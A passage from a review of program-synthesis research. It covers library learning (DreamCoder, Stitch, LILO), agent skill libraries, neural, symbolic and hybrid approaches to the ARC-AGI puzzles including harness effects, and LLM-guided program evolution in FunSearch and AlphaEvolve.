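
size of the block × number of places where it fits.

Filling a gap makes a template more specific, so it can never match more places than before. At each place, a block can save at most as many symbols as the code there contains. The total size of the code at all matching places is therefore an upper limit on what any completed version of the template could save. If Stitch has already found a block that saves more than this limit, it discards the template and all its completions.

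Stitch found reusable blocks in DreamCoder's own solutions a thousand to ten thousand times faster than DreamCoder did, used about a hundredth of the memory, and compressed the programs about as well or better. It also handled collections of 250 longer programs, on which DreamCoder ran out of time. Stitch cannot create blocks like "map" that take a function as input, so it sometimes compressed list programs less well than DreamCoder. Bowers and colleagues recovered many such blocks by running a few of DreamCoder's rewriting steps first, which took under 2% of the original computing time.

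In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) added language models to the loop. OpenAI's Codex reads a written description of each task and proposes programs, a conventional search looks for others, and Stitch extracts the shared parts. Another language model then gives each part a name and a short description. For example, it renamed fn_42, a pattern for "a, e, i, o or u", to vowel_regex. Grand and colleagues tested the system on editing strings, answering questions about scenes, and drawing. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks that each version solved over three runs.

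| Version | Strings | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with unnamed library | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named library | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and conventional search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO: named library and conventional search | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

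Giving the language model a library made it perform worse in all three domains. Naming the library's functions made the drop smaller on strings and scenes, but the model still did no better than it had without a library. LILO beat a language model with conventional search by less than a point in two domains and by 11 points in drawing, but its drawing results had a standard deviation of 22 points across runs.

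The library clearly helped conventional search. Grand and colleagues froze each library and ran a search without natural-language guidance. The search solved 22% of string tasks, 29% of scene tasks and 1% of drawing tasks with the starting programming language, and 64%, 93% and 41% with LILO's library.

Codex's training data already covered much of what DreamCoder had to learn. The data included text about vowels, for example, whereas an unguided search would have to consider 26⁵, or about 12 million, combinations of letters to find the concept. This is evidence for the absorption view. However, conventional search still found programs that Codex missed, especially in drawing, and Codex is several generations old.

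Explicit compression may still help with larger programs. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) compares Librarian, a system that rewrites code to minimise its total description length, with commercial coding agents on collections of competition programs. The paper reports that Librarian reduced the description length by 47% with a pass rate of 91%, while a Codex agent reduced it by 17% with a pass rate of 74%, and a Claude agent made the code 7% longer with a pass rate of 83%. Those agents date from mid-2025, so newer versions may well do better.

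### Agents that store skills

Developers now build libraries for language-model agents, which use tools to work on a task over many steps. A library entry is usually called a skill, which *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) defines as a reusable module, normally a folder of its own, that sets out how to do a certain kind of task. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), early systems such as Voyager stored working code, and later ones added written instructions, workflows and examples of using a computer. Adding a skill does not change the model's weights. Software for mathematicians has adopted the same idea. *VeriBase* (2026) cites DreamProver, which alternates between proving theorems and distilling reusable lemmas from the proofs, much as DreamCoder alternates between its wake and sleep phases.

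An agent that keeps a library usually also gets more attempts, which alone can explain an improvement. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined this problem in *LLM Library Learning Fails* by studying LEGO-Prover, in which one language model writes formal proofs and another refines a library of lemmas (*Library Learning Doesn't*, 2024). They found no evidence that the system directly reused any lemma it had learned, and its advantage over simple prompting disappeared when both had the same amount of computation.

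Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built this control into *SEAR*, a study of agents that write programs to control robots. On 330 simulated tasks, they compared agents that inherited a library of code and notes from earlier tasks with agents that started each task from nothing. They also split the time for a task into three fresh attempts and kept the best. The library raised success by an average of 12 percentage points when the model solved 30% to 80% of a family of tasks without it, by 3 points below that range, and by 0.9 points above it.

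Weak models rarely used what they had saved, and strong ones had little room to improve. On the hardest tasks, Kimi K3 improved from 30% to 52%. One reason was a routine for finding the long axis of a banana and gripping across it, which raised successes on a similar task from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47% without a library, 42% with its own and 61% with another model's. An agent that saves a false belief in its library also carries that mistake into later tasks.

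The trade-off between breadth and depth reappears here in a different form, because the agent still has to notice which skill applies even though it doesn't test every block in turn. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from a library of 200. Those models are old, and newer ones vary widely in how large a library they can handle. *SkillCoach* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Flash began to do worse with about 26 irrelevant skills in the library, and another model with about 194.

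In *Skill-Use* (2026), by contrast, performance fell when the library grew from one skill to ten, then changed little up to 30. In the larger libraries, most failures came from the agent using no skill. The way a system presents its library also matters. With 1,000 skills, an agent in *SkillAlign* (2026) scored 47.9 when it saw every skill in full and 72.1 when it saw compressed descriptions, though performance dropped again at 2,000.

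### Program learning as a model of human concepts

Ellis and his co-author Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also see program learning as a theory of the human mind, in which a concept is something like a small program. Knowing a letter would mean having a procedure for producing it, which would explain how a person can draw a new letter after seeing it once. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied this idea to handwritten characters in 2015. Library learning adds an account of expertise, in which people build new concepts out of older ones, as when they learn algebra before calculus.

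Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder's library to knowledge that experts can put into words, and its network to experts' intuition about which idea to try. They took the sleep phases as inspiration and did not intend them as a biological model. They noted that people choose their own problems, while DreamCoder works on the tasks it is given.

The behavioural evidence partly supports the theory. In earlier work on drawing by Lucas Tian, Ellis and others, library learning explained some of the ways people reuse parts, but the researchers also had to assume that people try to save movement. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to reproduce black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants combined a few basic shapes using seven operations and could save anything they made for later patterns.

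All but two participants saved at least one part. They needed about four steps per pattern, compared with about nine for the same constructions in basic operations. A computer search without a library ran out of its computing budget at the seventh pattern in one experiment and the ninth in the other, while people completed 92% and 82% of the patterns.

The two experiments differed in the order of the patterns. In the first, each pattern extended an earlier one, so a learner could do well by saving the parts that best compressed past solutions, as DreamCoder does. Both the participants and a DreamCoder-style program saved nearly ideal parts. In the second, each group of four patterns shared a hidden part, but saving it after seeing only the first pattern would have achieved little compression. The parts people saved compressed the full set of patterns better than those saved by the DreamCoder-style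 program or GPT-5.2. Hernandez Cano and colleagues concluded that people save parts they expect to need later.

That would mean DreamCoder's objective is wrong as a model of people, even if the broader idea of a growing library is right. The evidence for foresight is indirect, though, because nobody has yet built a program that predicts future tasks in this way and compared it with the participants. The experiment also pooled the parts that participants saved most often, and a group's most popular choices may be better than a typical person's. GPT-5.2 ran at a low reasoning setting. Most importantly, the experiment supplied the shapes, the operations and a button for saving parts, so it can show which parts people keep when they work in a small programming language, but not whether they think in one when nobody provides it.

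## Program search on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to reward solvers that work out a new rule for each puzzle, and he expected program search to do this better than trained networks. Competitors have been testing that prediction since 2020. ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet and Knoop launched to run contests on the puzzles, also checks many of the scores, so Chollet, the main proponent of the program-search theory, helps run its main test.

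### One puzzle, two ways to solve it

Each puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the whole output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, stored as a digit. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%.

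Real puzzles are larger than this made-up one, in which 0 is an empty cell and a slash starts a new row:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 2 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 | 0 3 2 / 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 |
| Test | 5 5 0 / 0 6 0 / 0 0 7 | ? |

Two rules fit the first example: mirror the grid from left to right, or slide everything two cells to the right. The second example rules out sliding because that would push the 3 off the edge. Mirroring the test input gives 0 5 5 / 0 6 0 / 7 0 0.

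One way to solve the puzzle, called induction, is to write a program and run it on both examples before trusting it on the test. Here the program is a single line of Python that reverses each row. The other way, transduction, is for a network to take in all five grids and write out the sixth grid cell by cell, without stating a rule. The solver can't check this prediction because there is no program to run on the examples.

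Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two methods under the same conditions. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand, each of which solved one training puzzle and could also generate new inputs for it. OpenAI's language models recombined these into about 100,000 new programs, which were run to produce the grids for new puzzles. Li and colleagues then trained copies of Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on these puzzles, some to write the program behind a puzzle and others to write the output grid.

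Models that write programs and models that predict the answer directly solved similar numbers of puzzles, but mostly different ones. Chance does not explain the difference, because models of the same kind solved much the same puzzles even when training began from different random weights. The program-writing models did better on counting and on rules with several steps, while direct prediction did better on looser judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

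In a larger experiment, the models trained on up to 400,000 puzzles. The program-writing model produced 20,000 candidate programs for each test puzzle and solved 38% of 400 public puzzles. Direct prediction solved 43%, helped by re-ranking its candidate answers and by test-time training, in which the network trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. A combined system used a program whenever one reproduced all the examples and otherwise used direct prediction. It solved 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% but far below the best person's 97.8%.

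A program can reproduce the examples with an incorrect rule. About 9% of the programs that reproduced them gave the wrong test answer. The sliding rule would do the same if the puzzle had only its first example.

Search also takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues cut the number of programs to a few hundred per puzzle to fit the official contest's limits. On the contest's private puzzles, program writing then solved 4%, direct prediction 18%, and the two together 19%.

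They also point out that the two kinds of model should in theory converge with unlimited training data, since a transformer can approximate any function. The split may therefore be specific to small models. Even the direct predictor relied partly on symbolic methods, because it was trained on grids that programs had generated. This is close to what the training version of the hybrid thesis describes.

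### From hand-built search to sampled Python

The first successful entries were entirely symbolic. Chollet predicted in 2020 that the winners of the first contest would use program synthesis, and Knoop and Chollet report that they all did. The top entry scored 19% with a brute-force search over hand-written grid operations, while GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, scored 0%. The same entry scored 39% on the public validation puzzles, but Li and colleagues note that its designer had looked at those puzzles while building it. This is a reason to discount scores on public puzzles.

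Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replaced the hand-written operations with a language model in 2024. As he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, ran them on the examples and chose among them by how well they reproduced the outputs. GPT-4o also revised some of its programs. The method solved 50% of the public test puzzles after six days of work, spent partly on worked examples for the prompt and better ways of writing grids as text. A version with 2,048 programs per puzzle scored 43% on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which capped the cost of a whole run at $10,000.

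The symbolic part of this system was only a Python interpreter and an exact comparison of grids. GPT-4o supplied the ideas that the 2020 winner's designer had written by hand, so the gain over 2020 came from a better source of guesses. In Chollet's terms, this was a crude form of the hybrid he wanted, in which a neural network proposes solutions and a program checks them.

Its weakness was that accuracy rose by only a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle. If beating it means scoring the 85% required for the contest's grand prize, his estimate implies a gain of about 2.7 percentage points per doubling.

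In October 2024, Knoop argued that since language models could not beat ARC-AGI, reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 could not either. He expected the solution to come from an outsider rather than a commercial laboratory, and thought that a model with seven billion parameters and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could do it. Chollet expected at the time that someone would solve the benchmark within a few years by combining deep learning with discrete program search.

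### o3 and what counts as a program

Two months later OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize tested it on 100 semi-private puzzles, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost at $26 per puzzle with six samples each, in a table whose prices ARC Prize has since revised. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, o3 scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle. Paying a person cost about $5 per puzzle.

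The second setting used about 172 times as much computation as the first and scored 12 points higher. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

Chollet interpreted this result as guided program search, with chains of thought as the programs, though he said he was speculating about the mechanism. He saw two differences from his own proposal. The first is that nothing executes these programs. The second is that the system cannot teach itself to write and judge them, unlike AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, and depends instead on chains of thought labelled by human experts.

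Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reported that scientists disagreed about how o3 works. The rival reading is that o3 is simply a language model trained by reinforcement learning. On this reading, it writes one long chain of thought, and what looks like search (trying an idea, noticing a contradiction, going back) is text that training has made more likely. The 1,024 samples fit either account, since one can run any language model 1,024 times and take the most common answer.

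o3's score doesn't show whether writing a chain of thought counts as searching for a program, but the answer matters a great deal for the theory. In October, the claim that general AI needs program search came with a risky prediction that models like o1 would fail on these puzzles. If a chain of thought counts as program search, o3's success confirms the theory, and so would the success of any later reasoning model. A failure would confirm it too, since one could say that the model had not searched well enough. On this reading, Chollet's prediction that a mixture of deep learning and program search would solve the benchmark came true. If a program must be something a computer can execute, his prediction looks wrong for o3, unless OpenAI's system was running code that nobody outside the company knew about.

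The looser reading still implies that a bigger language model without extended reasoning would not have been enough, and the evidence supports that. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize launched the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, its Greg Kamradt said that plain language models scored 0% on it and reasoning systems only single digits, in a note reproduced by Willison (2025). But these results support letting a model work at length on each problem, an idea that opponents of the hybrid thesis also accept.

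ARC Prize has since broadened the idea of a program further. The 2025 report by Chollet and colleagues describes the year's progress as the rise of the "refinement loop", which uses a feedback signal to turn one program into a slightly better one. In the report, a program can be Python code, English instructions, a chain of thought or the weights of a neural network. Ordinary training by gradient descent then counts as a kind of program refinement, so the theory no longer separates hybrids from neural networks.

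The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. According to The Decoder, the released version scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, where it cost $2.52 per puzzle. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computation. ARC Prize noted that systems writing a single chain of thought usually scored no more than about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, so the released o3 was either doing more than that or doing it much better.

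### Refinement systems and the models that overtook them

Independent developers wrote programs that used commercial models to search more cleverly than Greenblatt had. Jeremy Berman's first system, described in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python functions, tested them on the examples, and put the best ones into the prompts for the next round. It scored 53.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard.

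Berman's second system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, uses English instructions instead of Python. xAI's Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. If none of them solves all the examples, the model revises each of the best five separately. If that fails too, the system shows the model the five best attempts together and has it write five new ones, for a maximum of 40 attempts per puzzle.

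English can express rules that are awkward to code, but a model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes. The only exact step left is comparing the resulting grid with the right one. The newer system took back the top score with less symbolic machinery, although it also had a much stronger model. Another developer, E. Pang, kept Python and had his system build a library of reusable functions as it went, much as DreamCoder does.

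The AI company Poetiq returned to code with a system that, according to The Decoder, has the underlying model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the output, repairs errors and combines several independent runs. In late 2025 ARC Prize verified that the system raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much. This is the clearest verified gain from adding exact execution to a strong reasoning model, but it does not show how much of the gain came from running code and how much from the extra spending. Poetiq itself reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. It concedes that this solver is specialised for ARC-AGI but says the underlying method is general.

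Chollet and colleagues expected companies to build such refinement into their own models, and there were already signs of it. On one easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

General models then outscored the specialised systems. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026. Both results matched earlier top scores, at slightly higher cost. Plain language models had scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 sixteen months earlier.

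This is good evidence for the absorption view on puzzles of this type. It also counts against the design version of the hybrid thesis, because program search was supposed to have its clearest advantage on these puzzles, and a general-purpose model solved nine in ten of them.

The evidence would be stronger if the models had not been trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's tests present the puzzles as arrays of digits, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours. But Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its working that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, by accident or design, and that this probably helps, though they could not tell how much. Memorised answers can't explain success on unpublished puzzles, but thousands of similar puzzles are useful practice. A developer can also generate such puzzles with programs,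 as Li and colleagues did, and reward a model for exact answers. High scores without tools therefore do not refute the training version of the thesis.

### Small networks and a solver without any

The official contest runs on Kaggle, a competition website, under a limit that excludes commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the budget for contest entries as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. The 2025 winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Its network trained on many synthetic puzzles and then again on each test puzzle's examples. The second- and third-place teams, which scored 16.53% and 12.64%, also relied on neural networks, and none of the top three wrote and searched through explicit programs. Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they cut their budget, since program search suffers most when it can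 make only a few attempts.

Some entries used far smaller networks. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has seven million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and does not start from a pretrained language model. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the memory several times using the question and the draft, then rewrites the draft from the memory. Its reported scores are 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

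CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is closer to Chollet's theory. For each puzzle, it trains a new network of 76,000 parameters from random weights on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The training objective is minimum description length, the principle behind Chollet's plans at Ndea. A network's description length, unlike a program's, changes smoothly with small edits, so gradient descent can reduce it without any search. CompressARC solved only 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, but it had no training on other puzzles.

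Case and Danger approached the same principle from the opposite side with AlexNot, a program search that uses no neural network. They report that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. That is more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. The result is more impressive than the old brute-force scores because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed the puzzles that brute force could solve.

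Case and Danger describe a score of 13.33% as comparable to the top three contest entries of 2025, but those entries were tested on private puzzles. Anyone can look at public puzzles while writing pattern-matchers, and the 2020 winner scored twice as high on public puzzles as on hidden ones.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, which was practical because AlexNot gets through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes. The combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which is the stronger of their two results because they could not see the puzzles. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's 24.03%, but the true gain may be larger or smaller because Kaggle's running leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles, while the 24.03% comes from the private set. The result suggests that symbolic search still finds answers that a small network misses, as Li and colleagues found in 2024.

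The table compares the results on ARC-AGI-2.

| System | How it solves a puzzle | Score | Puzzles and source of the score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting, 2025 | chain of thought | 2.9% | semi-private, ARC Prize | $2.52 |
| NVARC, 2025 | network that trains on each puzzle | 24.03% | private, Kaggle | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | chain of thought | 31% | ARC Prize | $0.81 |
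| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq, 2025 | model writes Python, system runs and repairs it | 54% | ARC Prize | $31 |
| AlexNot, 2026 | symbolic search, no network | 13.33% | public, its authors | $0.000035 |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | chain of thought | 90.4% | ARC Prize | slightly above earlier leaders |

The hand-built systems no longer get the highest scores. The best argument for them is now cost, which Chollet can fairly call the more important measure because he defines intelligence in terms of efficiency.

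### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness gap

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so random exploration lowers the score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different scores for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 on the semi-private games. The set-ups differ only in the harness, the ordinary software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

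| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Costs are for whole runs, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, and the run cost less.

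On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. An OpenAI model's private reasoning disappears after each request, so the model has to work out the game again before every move. The adapter keeps that reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter also replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

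OpenAI had already argued for these settings in July, with an earlier model. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. It scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and wrote a sixth as many tokens. At the time, the official harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

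Astra's 37-point gap shows how badly a model learns a game when it repeatedly loses its earlier reasoning. The gap is not evidence that the model needed symbolic machinery, because neither setting adds a solver, a planner or a code interpreter.

ARC Prize considers the standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and thinks a future general AI should succeed on it. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. People widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the lower figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large increase.

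Astra was also efficient by the benchmark's measure. With the adapter and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. The result weakens the claim that networks can't learn new tasks from little experience. However, Chollet's formula also penalizes prior knowledge, and an action count leaves out everything Astra learned in training.

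Some of Astra's behaviour looks like what Chollet hoped for. It described the games in a shorthand it invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned sequence of moves. ARC Prize calls these notes compact symbolic world models. On these two harnesses, though, the network itself has to apply them. Nobody designed the notation into the system, so it fits the absorption view better than the design version.

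In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own programs as tools for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a route-finder, then added combat rules and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. People who favour the tool version can cite this test, but the 99.9% result did not depend on it.

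Results from other developers are harder to judge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which can have a model write an executable simulation of a game and plan with it, at 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, or about $119 per game. ARC Prize leaves it to readers to validate these entries. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on the standard one. The company ran that test itself, and a score on the public games would not be comparable with a score on the hidden ones.

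Elaborate harnesses do not always help. One of three winning entries at the first milestone of the 2026 Kaggle contest ran on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's freely downloadable model. ARC Prize noted that the entry's best run came with all of its extra machinery switched off.

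## Language models that improve programs by trial and scoring

Berman's ARC systems showed a language model its best failed attempts and asked for better ones. Google DeepMind had already used this idea on open problems in mathematics, where nobody knows the best answer but a short program can score an answer. Its systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are hybrids in which the symbolic part mostly runs programs and records their scores.

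### One candidate's path through the loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tested FunSearch on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different strings have digits that sum to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, 000, 001 and 002 cannot all belong to one cap set. The problem is to find how large a cap set can be for each *n*, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6.

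The researchers wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that doesn't break the rule. FunSearch changes only the function that sets the priorities. The first version of this function gives every string the same priority. If ties go to the string that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton collects exactly the strings made of 0s and 1s. For *n* = 3, that gives 8 strings, while the maximum is 9.

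To improve on this, FunSearch picks two functions from its store, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the lower-scoring one first, and adds the heading of version 2 with no code under it. The language model writes the missing function. Suppose this function gives priority 1 to strings whose third digit equals the sum of the squares of the first two (again counting 3 as 0), and priority 0 to the rest. The scorer runs the skeleton with this function and gets nine strings, one for each choice of the first two digits. The function enters the store with a score of 9, which makes it more likely to appear in later prompts. If it had crashed, run too long or produced an invalid set, FunSearch would have discarded it.

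FunSearch splits its store of programs into separate groups, called islands, that evolve independently, because a search that always built on its best program would soon fill the store with near copies. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

### What FunSearch found

For *n* = 8, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 strings in 4 of 140 runs. The previous record was 496, and the starting function gives 256. Each experiment used around a million samples from Codey, a Google model trained on code.

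FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow. The largest cap set has roughly *C*ⁿ strings, and mathematicians knew that *C* was between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch's first program raised the lower bound to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the code, noticed that it treated certain groups of digits alike, and restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry. That raised the bound to 2.2202, which accounted for most of the total gain.

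The third result was a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated data with 100,000 items, the usual rule (use the fullest bin that still has room) needed 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule needed 0.03% more than that minimum. FunSearch's rule uses a nearly full bin only if the item fits tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that are hard to fill.

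### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can change whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines. It uses stronger language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The language model usually returns a list of edits to an existing program.

AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for an answer instead of programs that construct it. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow call to a language model can then produce a program that tries millions of possible answers, each using little computation.

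AlphaEvolve's best-known result is an algorithm that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. Novikov and colleagues note that algorithms with fewer than 49 already existed, but these don't work when applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's does, and the saving grows with each repetition. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 49⁵, or about 282 million, multiplications with Strassen's method and 48⁵, or about 255 million, with AlphaEvolve's.

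The starting program was a standard gradient-descent search for such algorithms. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve altered the program's optimiser, starting values and objective, for example by adding a penalty that pushes the numbers towards integers or half-integers. The scorer rounds the numbers to exact values before checking the algorithm, so approximate solutions don't count. Of the 16 matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues list, AlphaEvolve beat the best known count on 14 and matched it on two.

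Google has also used some of AlphaEvolve's programs. One assigns jobs to machines in its data centres and recovers computing resources that would otherwise sit idle, on average 0.7% of the company's total. Another made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

### Discoveries and rediscoveries

Novikov and colleagues report that, on more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. For example, it arranged 593 spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

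*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* is a larger study of 67 problems by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao. Here too, AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered known results, though it improved on several and failed to match some. The new results include smaller Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In three, four and five dimensions, the formulas for their sizes have the same leading terms as the published ones and improve only on the smaller terms. The four-dimensional construction was close to a published one that the researchers had not given AlphaEvolve, though its language models may have learned the relevant ideas in training.

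On the related problem of Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better one, which beat the previous record.

### Which part does the work

Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's components one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier ones, when the prompt left out background information, when only one function could change, and when a single small model generated all the code. The first two changes also worsened results on the sphere problem. Results are averages of three runs.

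How much the choice of language model matters seems to depend on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch's results did not depend much on the code model used. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On an easy problem about autocorrelation (how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself), the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but beat the published record for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

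These tests do not show whether the elaborate rules for choosing and storing programs are necessary. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Repeated sampling generates many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling randomly selects from the programs that ran, regardless of score, and includes them in the next prompt. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. The table shows six of the nine problems, with the earlier records from Novikov and colleagues.

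| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
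| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
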